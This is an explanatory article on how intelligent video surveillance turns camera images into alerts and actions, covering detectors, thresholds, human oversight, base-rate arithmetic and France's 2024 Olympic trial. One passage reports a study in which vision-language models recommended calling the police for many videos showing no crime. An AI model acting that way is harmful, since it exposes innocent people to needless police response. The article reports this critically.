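# Automated decision-making in intelligent video surveillance: alarms, locked doors and refused entry

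## What a video surveillance system decides and does

Intelligent video surveillance is software that analyses camera images as they arrive and reports what it finds to people or acts on it. Suppliers also sell it as video analytics or smart CCTV (closed-circuit television). An ordinary camera system records a theft for somebody to look at afterwards, while an intelligent one can send a message during the theft and may also switch on a light, sound a siren or lock a door.

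Some researchers have wanted video surveillance software to act on what it detects, and others have wanted it to refer events to human operators. In *A Survey of Intelligent Video Surveillance Systems*, Fan, Liang and colleagues wanted software that describes what is happening and can "automatically take action", because sites had more cameras than operators could watch. Some of the ten specialists in a magazine discussion of the field (Porikli, Brémond and colleagues, 2013) had a more modest aim. One of them, Sharath Pankanti of IBM, described software that picks out events and leaves the operators to "adjudicate" them. Products now on sale do both, often at the same site.

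### From motion detection to rules in plain words

For a long time, cameras only recorded evidence. In 1939, for example, a California Highway Patrol officer carried a film camera on his dashboard to document traffic violations for court. Porikli and colleagues cite a 1963 US patent for a television system that detected changes by comparing averaged image points with earlier scans of the same scene, and another from 1966 for a system that raised an alarm when it found such differences.

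Background subtraction, a later form of motion detection, still separates moving things from a static scene. Its weakness is that clouds, shadows, a vibrating pole or dirt on the sensor also change the picture. *Object Detection with Multimodal Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives busy, changing scenes as the method's main difficulty.

Fan and colleagues divide the systems built since then into three generations: analogue cameras wired to a wall of monitors, cameras connected to computer vision, and networks that cover a wide area. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a third-generation project meant to let one operator monitor an area as complicated as a battlefield.

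Rules about zones and hours made motion detection more useful. An owner could draw a line around a yard and ask for an alert only if something crossed it after closing time. By 2013 James Ferryman of the University of Reading, another member of the magazine panel, thought that software could reliably detect a person entering a forbidden zone, but that most installed systems still gave too many false alarms. His example was SBInet, a "virtual fence" on the US–Mexican border that cost about a billion dollars. The US government cancelled it in 2011, when it still could not tell people from cars and animals.

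Trained detectors address that problem. Engineers feed the software large numbers of example images until it can pick out a person, a vehicle or a gun. It detects only the kinds of object it was trained to recognise. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation that wants limits on surveillance, Stanley (2025) quotes an industry insider's view that suppliers had sold these detectors "way beyond real-life performance".

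The newest systems use vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together and can describe a scene in words. *Large Language Models for Video Surveillance Applications* (2025) proposes using them to turn camera footage into text that staff can search. The larger change is that users can write their own rules, without an engineer having to train anything first. Stanley gives the example of a user who types "text me if the dog jumps on the couch". The same user can as easily ask for an alert whenever a Black man enters the neighbourhood. Stanley also reports a trade publication's test of one such product in early 2025, in which some results were impressive and others very bad. These models have changed quickly since, so the test is weak evidence about products on sale now. The older detectors remain in use, sometimes in combination with the new models.

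### From the camera to the record

All these methods follow the same sequence of camera, detector, alert, event rule, action and record. Vos gives an example of the full sequence in *AI, automation and the future of video monitoring*. Vos is in charge of product at Eagle Eye Networks, which sells this kind of software, so the example illustrates what a customer can buy rather than a documented incident.

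At 2:14 in the morning, a person is standing near the locked rear gate of a distribution warehouse. The camera sends its images to the detector, which marks anything that resembles a person and attaches a confidence score. If the score is 0.87 and the threshold is 0.80, the software raises an alert, a short message that reads "person, rear gate, 2:14", but it has not yet done anything at the gate.

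The system next checks the alert against an event rule, which the owner wrote in advance and which links a condition (a person at this gate, after hours) to a set of actions. It turns on floodlights, plays a recorded voice from an outdoor speaker and sends a video clip to a remote monitoring centre. Staff there watch the clip, conclude that the threat is real and contact the guards on site, who go to the gate. The system stores the event with its video.

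The person at the gate may have been a burglar or a driver who arrived early, but the system used the light and the voice before any employee had seen the picture. Only the guards' visit required a person's judgement.

The links match the four stages of automation that *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) restates: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The camera acquires the information and the detector analyses it. The event rule sets the action, so "decide" is a slightly misleading word for what the system does at 2:14. The software compares a number with a threshold and looks up an instruction. A person made the decision weeks or months earlier, without knowing who would be standing there.

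Some of these instructions are more carefully thought out than others. *Providing Physical Security via Video Event Awareness* describes a research system that Georgakopoulos and Baker built in 2006. The paper's running example is a rule for an office building, which counts a visitor as unescorted if he has been in a room that requires an escort without one for longer than, say, 30 seconds. The rule allows this delay because a visitor and his host rarely walk through a door at the same instant, and without it the system would raise an alert at every doorway. When a visitor breaks the rule, the system sends security staff an alert with the video and an explanation of how it reached its conclusion, but it does not lock any doors.

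Commercial products offer a much longer list of actions. InternetSoft's *When a Camera Stops Merely Watching* (2026), a supplier's page, lists actions from log entries, sirens and messages to refusing access and locking nearby doors. It also lists conditions for them, such as night only, a minimum number of seconds in view, or agreement between two cameras. In the page's sample code, the event for a recognised employee includes a confidence of 0.97. The command then sent to the door controller contains the door's name, a reason ("recognized_employee"), the event's number and an opening time of three seconds, but no confidence. Anyone who wants to know how sure the software was has to go back to the record.

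### What each action does to a person

The same alert can lead to very different treatment. The table lists the common actions roughly from mildest to harshest for the person.

| Action | Effect on the person | How staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | None at the time | Delete the entry |
| Message to staff | Somebody looks at them | Dismiss the message |
| Spoken warning | A fright, or embarrassment in front of others | Stop the recording and apologise |
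| Siren | Alarm for everyone within earshot | Switch it off |
| Police call | Officers arrive expecting a crime | Call again before they arrive |
| Refused entry | No access to the shop, workplace or home behind the door | Open the door, though the lost time and the insult remain |
| Locked exit | No way out, which in a fire can be fatal | Release the lock, if somebody can reach the controls in time |

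The ranking is a rule of thumb. A police call about a supposed gun can do far more harm than a shop door that stays shut, and locking someone out of their home in winter is worse than most sirens.

Harder actions do not always have longer-lasting results either. A siren is unpleasant but over in a minute, while a log entry has no immediate effect but can stay in a database for as long as the owner keeps it. The person it describes may never learn of it. Pankanti estimated that a busy city street produces tens of thousands of events per camera per day, counting only vehicles. At 20,000 events per camera per day, a thousand cameras would produce 600 million entries in 30 days. His own total, a trillion a month for at most a few thousand cameras, is far more than his figures support. Staff can search these entries with requests like "show me everyone who entered this building yesterday", so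 an entry that had no effect when the software made it can have one later.

### Where the human stands

Since the 1970s engineers have sorted automated systems by how much they leave to people. The best-known scheme is a list of ten levels by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), which runs from full human control to full computer autonomy. Shneiderman objects that a single line of this kind makes designers think every gain in automation must cost some human control, whereas a good design can have a lot of both. For surveillance the list is also too fine. What matters to the person at the gate is when, if at all, another human being can affect what happens, and there are four possibilities:

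- Human confirmation: the action waits until a person approves it. The visitor system of 2006 works like this, since guards see the evidence and then choose whether to go to the room.
- Human veto: the action goes ahead unless a person on duty stops or reverses it. MCAS, the flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down by itself and left it to the pilots to override.
- Review afterwards: nobody on duty is involved, and a person examines the case later, usually because somebody complained. Online platforms moderate content this way under EU law, as Verfassungsblog (2025) describes: software may take a post down, and qualified staff deal with the objection.
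- None: the action follows from the alert, with no provision for anyone to stop it or look at it again. A gate that opens for an authorised number plate, one of the functions Vos lists, can run like this.

Each position applies to a single action, not to a whole system. At the warehouse, the system turned on the floodlights and played the recorded voice without anyone's approval, but a person had to approve the guards' visit. Whether a system has "a human in the loop" therefore usually depends on the action.

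The position also changes what one needs to know about the detector. Suppose the detector at the warehouse raises 20 alerts in a month, and staff and drivers with every right to be there set off 19 of them. If an operator has to confirm each alert before anything happens, the 19 false alerts lead only to 19 short looks at a video clip, and one needs to know whether the operator still looks properly at the twentieth.

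Suppose the rule now sounds a siren after 15 seconds unless somebody cancels it. The detector is as accurate as before, but stopping a mistaken siren depends on whether a person is at the desk at three in the morning, has the clip on the screen and knows which button to press. Boeing's MCAS flight-control system shows the danger of leaving people unprepared to override automation. According to Shneiderman, its designers believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and Boeing had not trained pilots to switch it off. Two aircraft with MCAS crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing everyone on board.

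When review happens only after the system has acted, the main concern becomes the people wrongly affected by the 19 alerts. Anyone refused entry needs to know that software turned them away, whom to write to, and that the record will contain the reason. A review can correct the decision for the next visit, but it cannot restore the visit they lost. If there is no reviewer at all, all 19 mistakes affect people in full, and the only protections left are the choice of threshold, the testing before installation and the wording of the event rule.

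None of the four positions helps much with the opposite error, a missed detection. If the detector misses the burglar, the operator has nothing to confirm or cancel, and the burglary goes unnoticed until someone finds that stock is missing.

There is a respectable argument for leaving people out altogether when nobody could act fast enough. Shneiderman accepts it for airbags and pacemakers, provided they are very carefully designed, extensively tested and continually monitored in use. A stranger at a warehouse gate is less urgent, because the owner loses very little by taking a few seconds to look at a clip. A weapon alert in a school comes closer to that urgency, but it may set off a police response or lock doors, and those actions are near the bottom of the table, where mistakes are hardest to reverse. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS,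 2026), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, asks for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight the higher the risk to people, and allows lighter arrangements where the risk is low.

A system may be more automated in practice than it is on paper. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a decision as in effect automated when the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it ran alone. For example, if a monitoring centre sends a guard to every alert without opening the clip, no one is confirming the alerts, even though its procedures include human confirmation.

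## How software turns video into an alert

The software raised the warehouse alert because its confidence score, 0.87, exceeded the threshold of 0.80. To compute that score, it runs several programs in sequence, each working only on the output of the one before. *Ancilia* (Danesh Pazho, Neff and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete research system of this kind, built at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, and reports how much accuracy it loses across these steps.

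### From frames to tracked people

Most security cameras record 30 or 60 still pictures, or frames, a second. Analysing them all takes a lot of computing, so the software skips some. If a camera delivers 60 frames a second and the Ancilia system can process only 30, Ancilia drops every other frame. Other systems skip far more. Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, tested a system for police investigators that samples one frame a second. At that rate, a gun visible for 0.8 seconds has a one-in-five chance of not appearing in any sampled frame.

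The object detector then searches each frame and gives each object it finds a rectangular box, a label such as "person" and a confidence score. Ancilia uses a detector called YOLOv5. Its standard version has no label for firearms, so anyone who wants gun alerts must first train it on pictures of guns. YOLOv5 scored 49 out of 100 for mean average precision on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The score depends on both finding objects and drawing tight boxes, so 49 does not mean that the detector misses half the people. The best detectors of the time scored about 16 points more but were too slow for live video.

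Distance limits what any detector can recognise. At 20 metres, a camera with a picture 1,280 pixels wide and a 90-degree view covers a strip 40 metres across. Each metre gets 32 pixels, so a pistol 20 centimetres long is about six pixels long, barely enough to tell it from a phone. Narrowing the view to 36 degrees gives the pistol about 20 pixels, but the camera then covers only 13 metres. Darkness, or a body in front of the gun, further reduces the visible detail. *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017) tested an early gun detector on 30 scenes in which a human viewer could see the pistol clearly. The detector found it in 27 and missed it in three because of poor contrast, fast movement and guns in the background.

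A detector processes each frame separately. A tracker links the boxes across frames, so that the person in frame 12 keeps the identity number they had in frame 11. Ancilia's tracker, ByteTrack, relies on position alone. Trackers usually measure a match by dividing the overlap of two boxes by the total area they cover together (intersection over union). If a 100-pixel-wide box around someone walking sideways moves 20 pixels between frames, the value is 80/120, or 0.67, and the match is easy. If the software skips frames and the box moves 60 pixels, the value falls to 40/160, or 0.25. At 100 pixels, the boxes no longer overlap. Danesh Pazho and colleagues accept five frames a second as enough for following pedestrians. Even at a higher rate, someone who walks behind a pillar can come out with a new number.

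### Lines, zones and time limits

Once each person has a number and a position, the event rule is simple geometry. The software can take the middle of the box's lower edge, roughly where the feet are, as the position (x, y). For a line from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) it calculates

d = (x₂ − x₁)(y − y₁) − (y₂ − y₁)(x − x₁)

which is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other. If the sign changes between two frames for the same identity number, and the position lies between the ends of the line, the person has crossed it. For time spent in a zone, the software counts the frames in which the position is inside and divides by the frame rate. A 30-second limit, like the one for unescorted visitors in the research system of 2006, takes 450 frames at 15 frames a second.

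The tracker's mistakes cause errors in these rules. If a visitor disappears behind a pillar after 25 seconds and the tracker gives him a new number when he reappears, the count restarts at zero, and he can stay for 55 seconds in total before the system raises an alert. If a parked car hides somebody's legs, the box ends at the car's roof, and the software places the person further from the camera than they are, possibly on the wrong side of the line.

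### Requiring a detection to persist

Scores flicker. A shadow may get a high score in one frame and a low one in the next, so many systems require a detection to last before they raise an alert. If sⱼ is the confidence score in frame j and t is the threshold, the software raises an alert at frame i when at least k of the last n scores are above t:

Σ [sⱼ > t] ≥ k, for j from i − n + 1 to i

The bracket equals 1 when the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the warehouse uses t = 0.80, n = 5 and k = 3.

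| Frame | Score | Scores above 0.80 in the last five frames | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 0.83 | 2 | No |
| 5 | 0.79 | 2 | No |
| 6 | 0.87 | 3 | Yes |

Without the rule, the alert would have come at frame 2. At five frames a second, waiting until frame 6 costs 0.8 seconds.

Requiring three detections in five frames can greatly reduce false alarms. If the detector wrongly scores an empty yard above 0.80 in one frame out of 50, at random, three or more such frames will fall within the same five only about once in 13,000 times. The rule also discards some real people. Someone detected in 70% of frames satisfies it in 84% of five-frame windows, but someone far away, detected in 30% of frames, satisfies it in only 16%. These figures assume that errors are independent from frame to frame, and often they are not. A coat on a hook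 that looks like a person in every frame will pass the rule whatever the value of k.

Frigate, a video recorder with built-in detection, uses a similar rule, according to its documentation page *object filters*. The program discards any detection below a minimum score, takes the median of the object's recent scores and compares it with the threshold. With five scores, a median above 0.80 means at least three are above 0.80, so the alert in the table would again come at frame 6. Frigate displays the score for a single frame, the median and the highest median so far, so an operator who reads "0.95" needs to know which one it is.

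*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that checks of this kind cut one system's false-alarm rate for fire from 52% to 4%. The system also filtered by size, colour and place, but the paper attributes most of the gain to persistence. This is one team's result for its own system. *MULTICAST* (2021) describes a handgun alarm with several confirmation levels, the highest of which can require the gun to be detected in five frames. An owner could have a low level send a message and only the highest sound the siren.

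Some systems require a score to stay high for one kind of alert but not for another. *From Lab to Field* (Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues, 2023) describes a system based on Ancilia that was installed at a community college. It raises an alert for a prohibited object after a single score above the threshold, but for behaviour the score must stay high for three consecutive batches of 30 frames. With 16 cameras the system ran at 16.5 frames a second, so three batches take about five and a half seconds.

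### Detectors for actions and unusual behaviour

A labelled box is enough to flag a person at the gate, but not a fight or a fall. Detectors for fights and falls need different training, and their scores mean different things.

| Detector | What engineers train it on | What its score means |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | Labelled pictures of each kind of object | How strongly part of a frame resembles that kind |
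| Action recognition | Labelled clips of each action | How well a clip fits one action on a fixed list, compared with the others |
| Anomaly detection | Ordinary footage, without examples of incidents | How far a movement departs from that footage |
| Vision-language model | Large general collections of pictures and text, often with nothing from the site | How settled the model was on the words of its answer, if it gives a score at all |

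Ancilia detects both actions and anomalies from people's poses. Another program marks each person's joints, and the behaviour detectors receive only these stick figures, 30 frames at a time. This saves computing and leaves out faces and skin colour, but makes detection less accurate. Rahimi Ardabili, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding Policy and Technical Aspects of AI-Enabled Smart Video Surveillance* that using poses instead of full pictures lowers scores from 97.48 to 73.72 for anomaly detection and from 96 to 83.07 for action recognition.

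Danesh Pazho and colleagues tested whether a fast pipeline made action recognition less accurate. They trained two action recognisers on poses extracted by Ancilia, and again on poses published by other researchers. At 30 frames a second, the better recogniser named the right action in 91.99% of test clips with Ancilia's poses and 92.76% with the published ones. At 15 frames a second, the figures were 88.79% and 91.96%. The test clips are short and each shows one listed action, whereas a live camera mostly records things that are not on any list.

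Anomaly detection does not need examples of crime, which are rare. The software learns to reconstruct or predict normal movement, and its score rises with its error. A high score therefore means that the movement is unusual for that place, not that it is dangerous. The college system also has a simpler version, which compares the number of people in view with past numbers for the same camera. It labelled two people as high occupancy at a weekend and as normal on a weekday. It flags a count more than two standard deviations above the average for that hour. If the counts followed a perfect bell curve, 2.3% of them would be that high, so a camera that counted every five seconds and always had people in view would produce about 16 flags an hour with nothing wrong.

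On ShanghaiTech, a public set of campus footage, the better of Ancilia's two anomaly detectors reached an AUC of 0.72. This is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its equal error rate was 0.32, which means that when the threshold is set so that both error rates are equal, the detector flags 32% of normal frames and misses 32% of abnormal ones. Danesh Pazho and colleagues stress that the same detector reached only 0.74 with its original data, so their pipeline loses little accuracy, but the detector was weak to begin with. On normal footage at 20 frames a second, it would wrongly flag about six frames every second.

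### Keeping up with live cameras

Danesh Pazho and colleagues tested Ancilia's speed on recorded street scenes with different numbers of people. The table gives the frames processed per second for each camera and the delay between a frame arriving and the result, on a workstation with three high-end graphics cards.

| Crowd | 1 camera | 4 cameras | 8 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (70 detections a second) | 97 frames, 0.9 s | 56 frames, 1.6 s | 27 frames, 2.8 s |
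| Heavy (216) | 67 frames, 1.5 s | 34 frames, 4.0 s | 15 frames, 9.5 s |
| Extreme (744) | 19 frames, 5.7 s | 10 frames, 12.5 s | 4 frames, 31.2 s |

The pose program runs once for every person, so the system slows down as more people enter the scene. Danesh Pazho and colleagues find that behaviour detectors often perform poorly below ten frames a second, and they advise against using more than four cameras per machine in extreme crowds. Their system is slowest in dense crowds like the one in Itaewon, South Korea, where a crush killed more than 150 people, a disaster they think smart surveillance could have prevented.

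At the college, Yao and colleagues measured the time between an event and the alert reaching a phone. They placed forbidden objects in view and had trained participants stage fights. With four video streams, the average delay was 4.7 seconds for an object and 9.3 seconds for a fight. With 16 streams, it was 19.7 and 26.8 seconds. A delay of 27 seconds hardly matters for an abandoned bag, but some fights are over by then. These tests did not measure how often warnings are wrong on an ordinary day. The 21-hour endurance run provides little evidence of this either, because it took place during the summer break, when few people were about.

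### Asking a vision-language model

Cavasin and colleagues tested four vision-language models on real surveillance footage of 13 kinds of crime. They asked the models a yes/no question about each frame, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?", in three different wordings. They also checked 5,909 frames by eye to see which visibly showed the crime.

| Model | Flagged, of frames showing the crime | Flagged, of the other frames |
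|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% |

InstructBLIP finds nearly everything because it answers yes to nearly everything. Qwen2.5-VL is much more selective, but missing an event in one frame matters less if the model catches it in another. It flagged at least one frame in 67% of all the crime videos, but in only 23% of those labelled as shootings. Some of the missed events could not be detected because they were out of view or the picture had frozen. All four models are small and were released between 2023 and 2025, so the table is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. They fit on a single graphics card, which makes them realistic candidates for a site that wants to keep its video on its own computers.

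The confidence score in this test is the average probability of the most likely word fragment at each step of the answer. A wrong yes can score as high as a right one. Cavasin and colleagues therefore used the score only to sort flagged frames for a person to review, and warn against reading it as the probability that a crime occurred. An owner who reuses an object detector's threshold of 0.80 with one of these models should not expect it to mean the same thing.

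The wording of the question matters a great deal. Under one of the three wordings, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80% of the frames, which the software counted as no alert. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a light Google model, on clips of one to three seconds. When they asked only whether a clip contained abnormal behaviour, the model was nearly always right when it said yes, but it usually caught fewer than 10% of the abnormal clips. Naming the events to look for raised the best result to 53%, with 81% of its alerts correct. A longer version of the question, with the same list of events, caught 9%. (Test sets contain far more incidents than an ordinary camera records, which flatters the share of correct alerts.)

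*Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls this tendency to see nothing wrong "normality bias". Models can also err in the opposite direction when the question changes. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), older versions of Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police for around 40% of home-camera videos that showed no crime. An event rule worded as "is this a crime?" may therefore give quite different results from one worded as "should somebody call the police?" on the same video.

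In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) used a less direct method, in which four small models each described a clip in words and a second program judged which label the description supported. On clips that showed either a fight or normal behaviour, accuracy was 82% to 86%, and false-positive rates were 8.5% to 24.5%. Blurring faces to protect privacy raised one model's false-positive rate from 20.5% to 31%. Benschop and colleagues consider such models promising for detecting fights but not yet reliable enough for complex surveillance without human supervision.

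Speed is a separate obstacle. *ESOM* (2026) criticises most anomaly detectors built on these models for ignoring whether they can keep pace with live video. In the tests by Cavasin and colleagues, the models needed between 90 and 350 milliseconds a frame, so one graphics card can serve between two and eleven cameras if it analyses one frame a second from each. A common answer is to run a lightweight detector on everything and call the larger model only when the detector finds something. *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (2026) proposes this for crowds, and uses the language model only to explain an anomaly, so that its biases do not affect the detection. NVIDIA's *How Real-Time Video Alert Systems Detect and Notify Operators Across Camera Networks*, a supplier's page from 2026, instead has the larger model check each event and filter out false alarms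 before they reach an operator. The page contains no error figures.

A second check can remove false alerts, but it may also reject real ones, and it cannot recover events that the first detector missed. If the first detector catches 80% of events and the second check confirms 70% of those, the system reports 56% of all events.

### Cameras and places outside the tests

Some cameras are not connected to the software, often because each additional one slows down the rest. In the college's eight-camera set-up, the software covered entrances, hallways and common areas, and it covered the car parks only in the twelve-camera set-up. With eight cameras connected, a fight in a car park would have raised no alert, even if another camera had been pointing at it. In a survey of 410 people in Charlotte that Yao and colleagues report alongside the college test, car parks were where most respondents (54%)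 worried about safety.

Connected cameras may still record scenes unlike the training data. The Gemini model that caught 53% of abnormal clips in ShanghaiTech caught at most 34% in CHAD, a second set with sharper pictures, so better cameras alone may not solve this problem. People may also try to avoid detection, which tests on ordinary footage do not measure. At the college, Yao and colleagues installed the published detectors without further training. The accuracy figures they give for each detector come from the original public test sets, not from the college's own corridors.

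## How often alerts are wrong

How many of a detector's alerts are wrong depends on its accuracy and on how often the event happens in front of the cameras, so an owner cannot predict it from test scores alone.

### From recall to precision

If ten people climb a fence in a year and the system raises an alert for nine of them, its recall, the share of real events it catches, is 90%. The false-alert rate is the number of alerts raised when no real event occurred, conveniently measured per camera-hour (one camera running for one hour). Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. An operator about to open an alert needs to know the precision because it gives the chance that the alert is real.

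Precision follows from the other two figures and the base rate. Let b be the number of real events per camera-hour, r the recall and f the number of false alerts per camera-hour. Over H camera-hours the system raises r × b × H right alerts and f × H false ones. H cancels out, which leaves

precision = r × b / (r × b + f)

A hypothetical school district runs 7,000 cameras for 12 hours a day, 180 days a year, with software that detects guns. The software raises one false alert per 1,000 camera-hours and has a recall of 90%. During the year, one person carries a real gun in view of a camera.

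- The cameras run for 7,000 × 12 = 84,000 hours a day, so there are 84 false alerts a day.
- Over 180 days that makes 15,120 false alerts.
- The expected number of right alerts is 0.9.
- Precision is 0.9 / (0.9 + 15,120), or about 0.006%.

About one alert in 16,800 is right. Each camera in this district raises a false alert only about twice a year, so a principal who tried the software on a few cameras for a month would probably think it excellent. Better recall would hardly help, since even if the software never missed a gun, only 0.0066% of its alerts would be right. An alert would be as likely to be right as wrong only if the software raised just one false alert per 16.8 million camera-hours.

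The same detector would have much higher precision where the event is more common. On a railway line that somebody strays onto once per 1,000 camera-hours, the same recall and false-alert rate would give a precision of 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%.

Wrong alerts can also look very rare when they are counted as a share of all faces scanned instead of all alerts. Police in Western Australia counted nine wrong alerts in a trial of face recognition. According to KultureGeek's *Reconnaissance faciale*, that is about 3% of the 292 alerts, but the police stressed that it was 0.00065% of the 1.38 million faces scanned.

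### Moving the threshold

The school district could raise the threshold so that the software reports only the strongest matches. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) lists choosing a threshold among the difficulties of real deployment, because a low threshold produces many false alerts and a high one misses real events. The table shows three threshold settings for the invented example.

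| Threshold | Recall | False alerts a day | False alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 97% | 840 | 151,200 | 0.0006% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 84 | 15,120 | 0.006% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8.4 | 1,512 | 0.04% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 removes nine out of ten false alerts, but the chance of missing the gun rises from one in ten to four in ten. Even at 0.95, only about one alert in 2,500 is right. When guns are this rare, no threshold gives good precision unless the scores for real guns barely overlap with the scores for everything else.

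### When it pays to act on an alert

How much precision an owner needs depends on what happens after the alert. Let p be the probability that an alert is right, B the benefit of acting on a right alert and C the cost of acting on a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

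p > C / (C + B)

If B is 50 times C, the limit is 1/51, so acting is worthwhile once the probability of real danger reaches about 2%. Alerts that are wrong 49 times out of 50 can therefore be worth acting on if the action has only minor drawbacks and the danger is serious.

The school's alerts, at 0.006%, are far below that limit. An automatic siren would be worthwhile there only if the benefit of one justified siren outweighed the harm of 16,800 unjustified ones. That is conceivable when lives are at stake, but the harm would be large. If every false siren took half an hour from 1,000 people, 16,800 of them would take 8.4 million hours, or about 960 years, in addition to the fright and the risk of armed police arriving unnecessarily.

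A siren and a locked exit need different limits because wrongly locking an exit does much more harm than sounding a false siren. Suppose a justified siren has a benefit of 50 and a false one does harm of 1, which gives the 2% limit. Locking an exit might also have a benefit of 50 when the alert is right, but do harm of 25 when it is wrong, because people may need to get out. The limit is then 25/75, or 33%. If the probability that the alert is right is 10%, the owner should sound the siren and leave the exit open. Locking an exit can do harm even when the alert is right, if it shuts people in with the attacker. B is then negative, and no probability is high enough to justify locking the exit.

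B also depends on the alternatives. If an operator can check the clip in ten seconds, the only benefit of sounding the siren at once is that it sounds ten seconds sooner, while a false siren does as much harm as before. The rule also adds up harms and benefits that fall on different people. A shop that turns away the wrong customer loses a sale, but the customer bears most of the other harm, so an owner who counts only the shop's losses will set the limit too low.

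The limit is a probability, but the software's threshold is a score. An owner can convert one into the other by sorting some months of checked alerts by score and finding the score at which the required share were right. That works for events that happen every week. With one gun a year, the school has too few real cases to do this and has to rely on tests run elsewhere.

### The French trial of 2024

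The fullest public account of such software in everyday use comes from France, which tried it out around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. The law that allowed the trial also required an evaluation committee, which reported its findings in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025). Between April and December 2024, the software analysed images from about 800 cameras in some 70 places, during about 30 events. It looked for up to eight kinds of situation and did not recognise faces. Every alert went to a trained operator and identified the camera and the kind of situation, but did not mark what in the image had caused it. Any further action required a person's decision.

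The Paris police connected up to about 190 cameras to the software, the railway company SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP up to 300 each at a time, and the city of Cannes 17. Wintics supplied the software for the first three, and Videtics supplied it for Cannes. For each camera, staff drew the zones to watch and set limits, such as the number of people per square metre. The suppliers had trained their detectors beforehand, and the trial's rules did not allow further training on footage from these cameras.

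The table gives the number of alerts and the share that were correct, meaning that what the software flagged was really there. SNCF's figures for density and crowd movement come from the Senate's review of the trial, Dumont and de La Gontrie's *Rapport d'information* (2025).

| Use | User and period | Alerts | Correct | Committee's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 79% | Broadly satisfactory |
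| | SNCF, all events | 893 | 74% | |
| Moving the wrong way | Police, Paralympics | 21 | 100% | Broadly satisfactory |
| Too many people in one place | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 88% | Broadly satisfactory |
| | Police, Paralympics | 401 | 90% | |
| | SNCF, all events | 28 | 100% | |
| Sudden crowd movement | SNCF, all events | 2 | 1 of 2 | Uncertain |
| | Police, Paralympics | 2 | 2 of 2 | |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 22% | Uneven |
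| | SNCF, all events | 629 | 33% | |
| Firearms | Cannes | No comparable count | – | Uneven |
| Fire | Police, Paralympics | 7 | 4 of 7 | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Police (set-up only), Cannes | No comparable count | None | Very unsatisfactory |

Each user counted its own alerts by its own criteria, and some of the figures conflict. The committee says more than 80% of SNCF's Olympic alerts were correct, but by its own counts the share was at most 78%. It also lists crowd movement among the satisfactory uses in one passage, but calls the results uncertain in its fuller discussion. The police gave no figures for the Olympics themselves.

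Correct alerts can also be useless. The committee distinguishes technical errors, where the software reports something that is not there, from accurate alerts that are of no use, such as one for a maintenance worker on the tracks. During the Olympics, SNCF's software raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 102 were correct. But 81 of those were for cleaning and maintenance equipment, which left 21 that SNCF thought relevant, or 8% of the total. Over the whole trial, according to Dumont and de La Gontrie, SNCF judged 357 of the 1,012 alerts its operators handled to be useful, or 35%. At RATP, 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics led operators to contact the security control room 14 times.

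SNCF's counts also show how much the base rate matters. Its software raised 657 false alerts in 56 days. Even if 300 cameras ran round the clock, that is 1.6 false alerts per 1,000 camera-hours, a higher rate than the invented gun detector's. Yet about 58% of SNCF's alerts were correct, because people stray into forbidden parts of stations far more often than they bring guns into schools. The software reported 660 real intrusions, about 12 a day.

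Results were much worse in Cannes. During its film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, about two a minute for the single police officer on duty. Officers reviewed 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone. Even for the two uses that worked best, detecting intrusion and wrong-way movement, fewer than 40% of alerts were correct. The software mistook an outstretched arm or someone scratching their nose for a gun, and it missed guns that police officers wore close to the body.

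By the time of the Christmas market, Cannes had chosen cameras mounted lower and raised the thresholds, and the supplier had improved the settings. The software now detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol, but it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons. Officers in Cannes responded in person to only one alert, which was for a blunt katana won at a fairground stall.

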